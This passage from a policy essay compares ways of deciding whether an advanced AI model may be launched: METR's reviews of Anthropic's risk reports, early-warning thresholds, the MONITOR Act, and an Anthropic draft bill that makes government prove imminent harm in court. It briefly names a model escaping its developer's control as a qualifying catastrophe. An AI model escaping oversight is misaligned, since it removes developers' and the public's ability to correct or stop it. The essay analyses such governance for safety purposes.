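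A safety argument that depends on a model's limited capability weakens as models become more capable. The review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion about the models it had in July, but offers little support for launching their successors. A method that would yield a low estimate whether the risk was low or high should hardly change anyone's view of the risk.

The terms of the review also limited what Jurkovic and colleagues could establish. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions before publication.

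Anthropic must explain its judgment, but METR cannot stop a launch if the explanation is inadequate. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

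Both judgments can be right, because an early warning should come before the danger is serious. But a threshold gives less warning if the company and its reviewers can't tell whether a model has crossed it. The August report also lists updates to Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Changing a threshold may correct a mistake, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the company has kept to its original criteria.

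### Two bills with opposite defaults

Two American proposals would give the government power to stop a launch, but they place the burden on different sides. Neither is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. Together with the two companies' own practices, they give four different arrangements:

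| Arrangement | Who must make the case | If the question stays open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staged reviews | The developer, to its own reviewers | The model stays at its current stage |
| Anthropic's report and METR's review | The developer, to the public | The models can stay in use |
| MONITOR Act | The developer, to the government | No release without approval |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government, to a court | The release can go ahead |

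The draft bill sets a demanding standard. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

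Requiring proof of imminent harm is a poor test for whether a court should block an irreversible launch, such as publishing a model's weights. If the government can prove before publication only that harm will come eventually, it may lose the case. By the time the harm is imminent, the weights have been copied and a court order cannot recall them.

The draft does not give the court a numerical standard. If judges required proof that a catastrophe was more likely than not, the usual standard in US civil cases, a launch with a 40 percent risk could go ahead. In the standard example, that launch is worth −34. Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public.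 Calvin objects that the draft does not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

The government would also depend on evidence from evaluators, who could accept money from the company they assessed as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

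Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft bill left out some of what the company wanted in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company also promised to rewrite the wording that would override some state laws.

A serious argument for involving a court is that officials who can stop a release by withholding approval could block a safe model for political reasons or take too long. Hashim attributes the draft partly to Anthropic's treatment by a "capricious executive branch". Making the government prove its case protects developers against such abuse, but also lets them launch while the evidence is incomplete.

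A law could apply different standards to a short hold and a permanent ban. Officials might impose the hold on limited evidence, then have to persuade a court to extend it. In the standard example, a hold that reveals whether the launch is safe and loses a tenth of the gain is worthwhile at any risk above 1 percent, while a permanent ban is worthwhile only above 9.1 percent.
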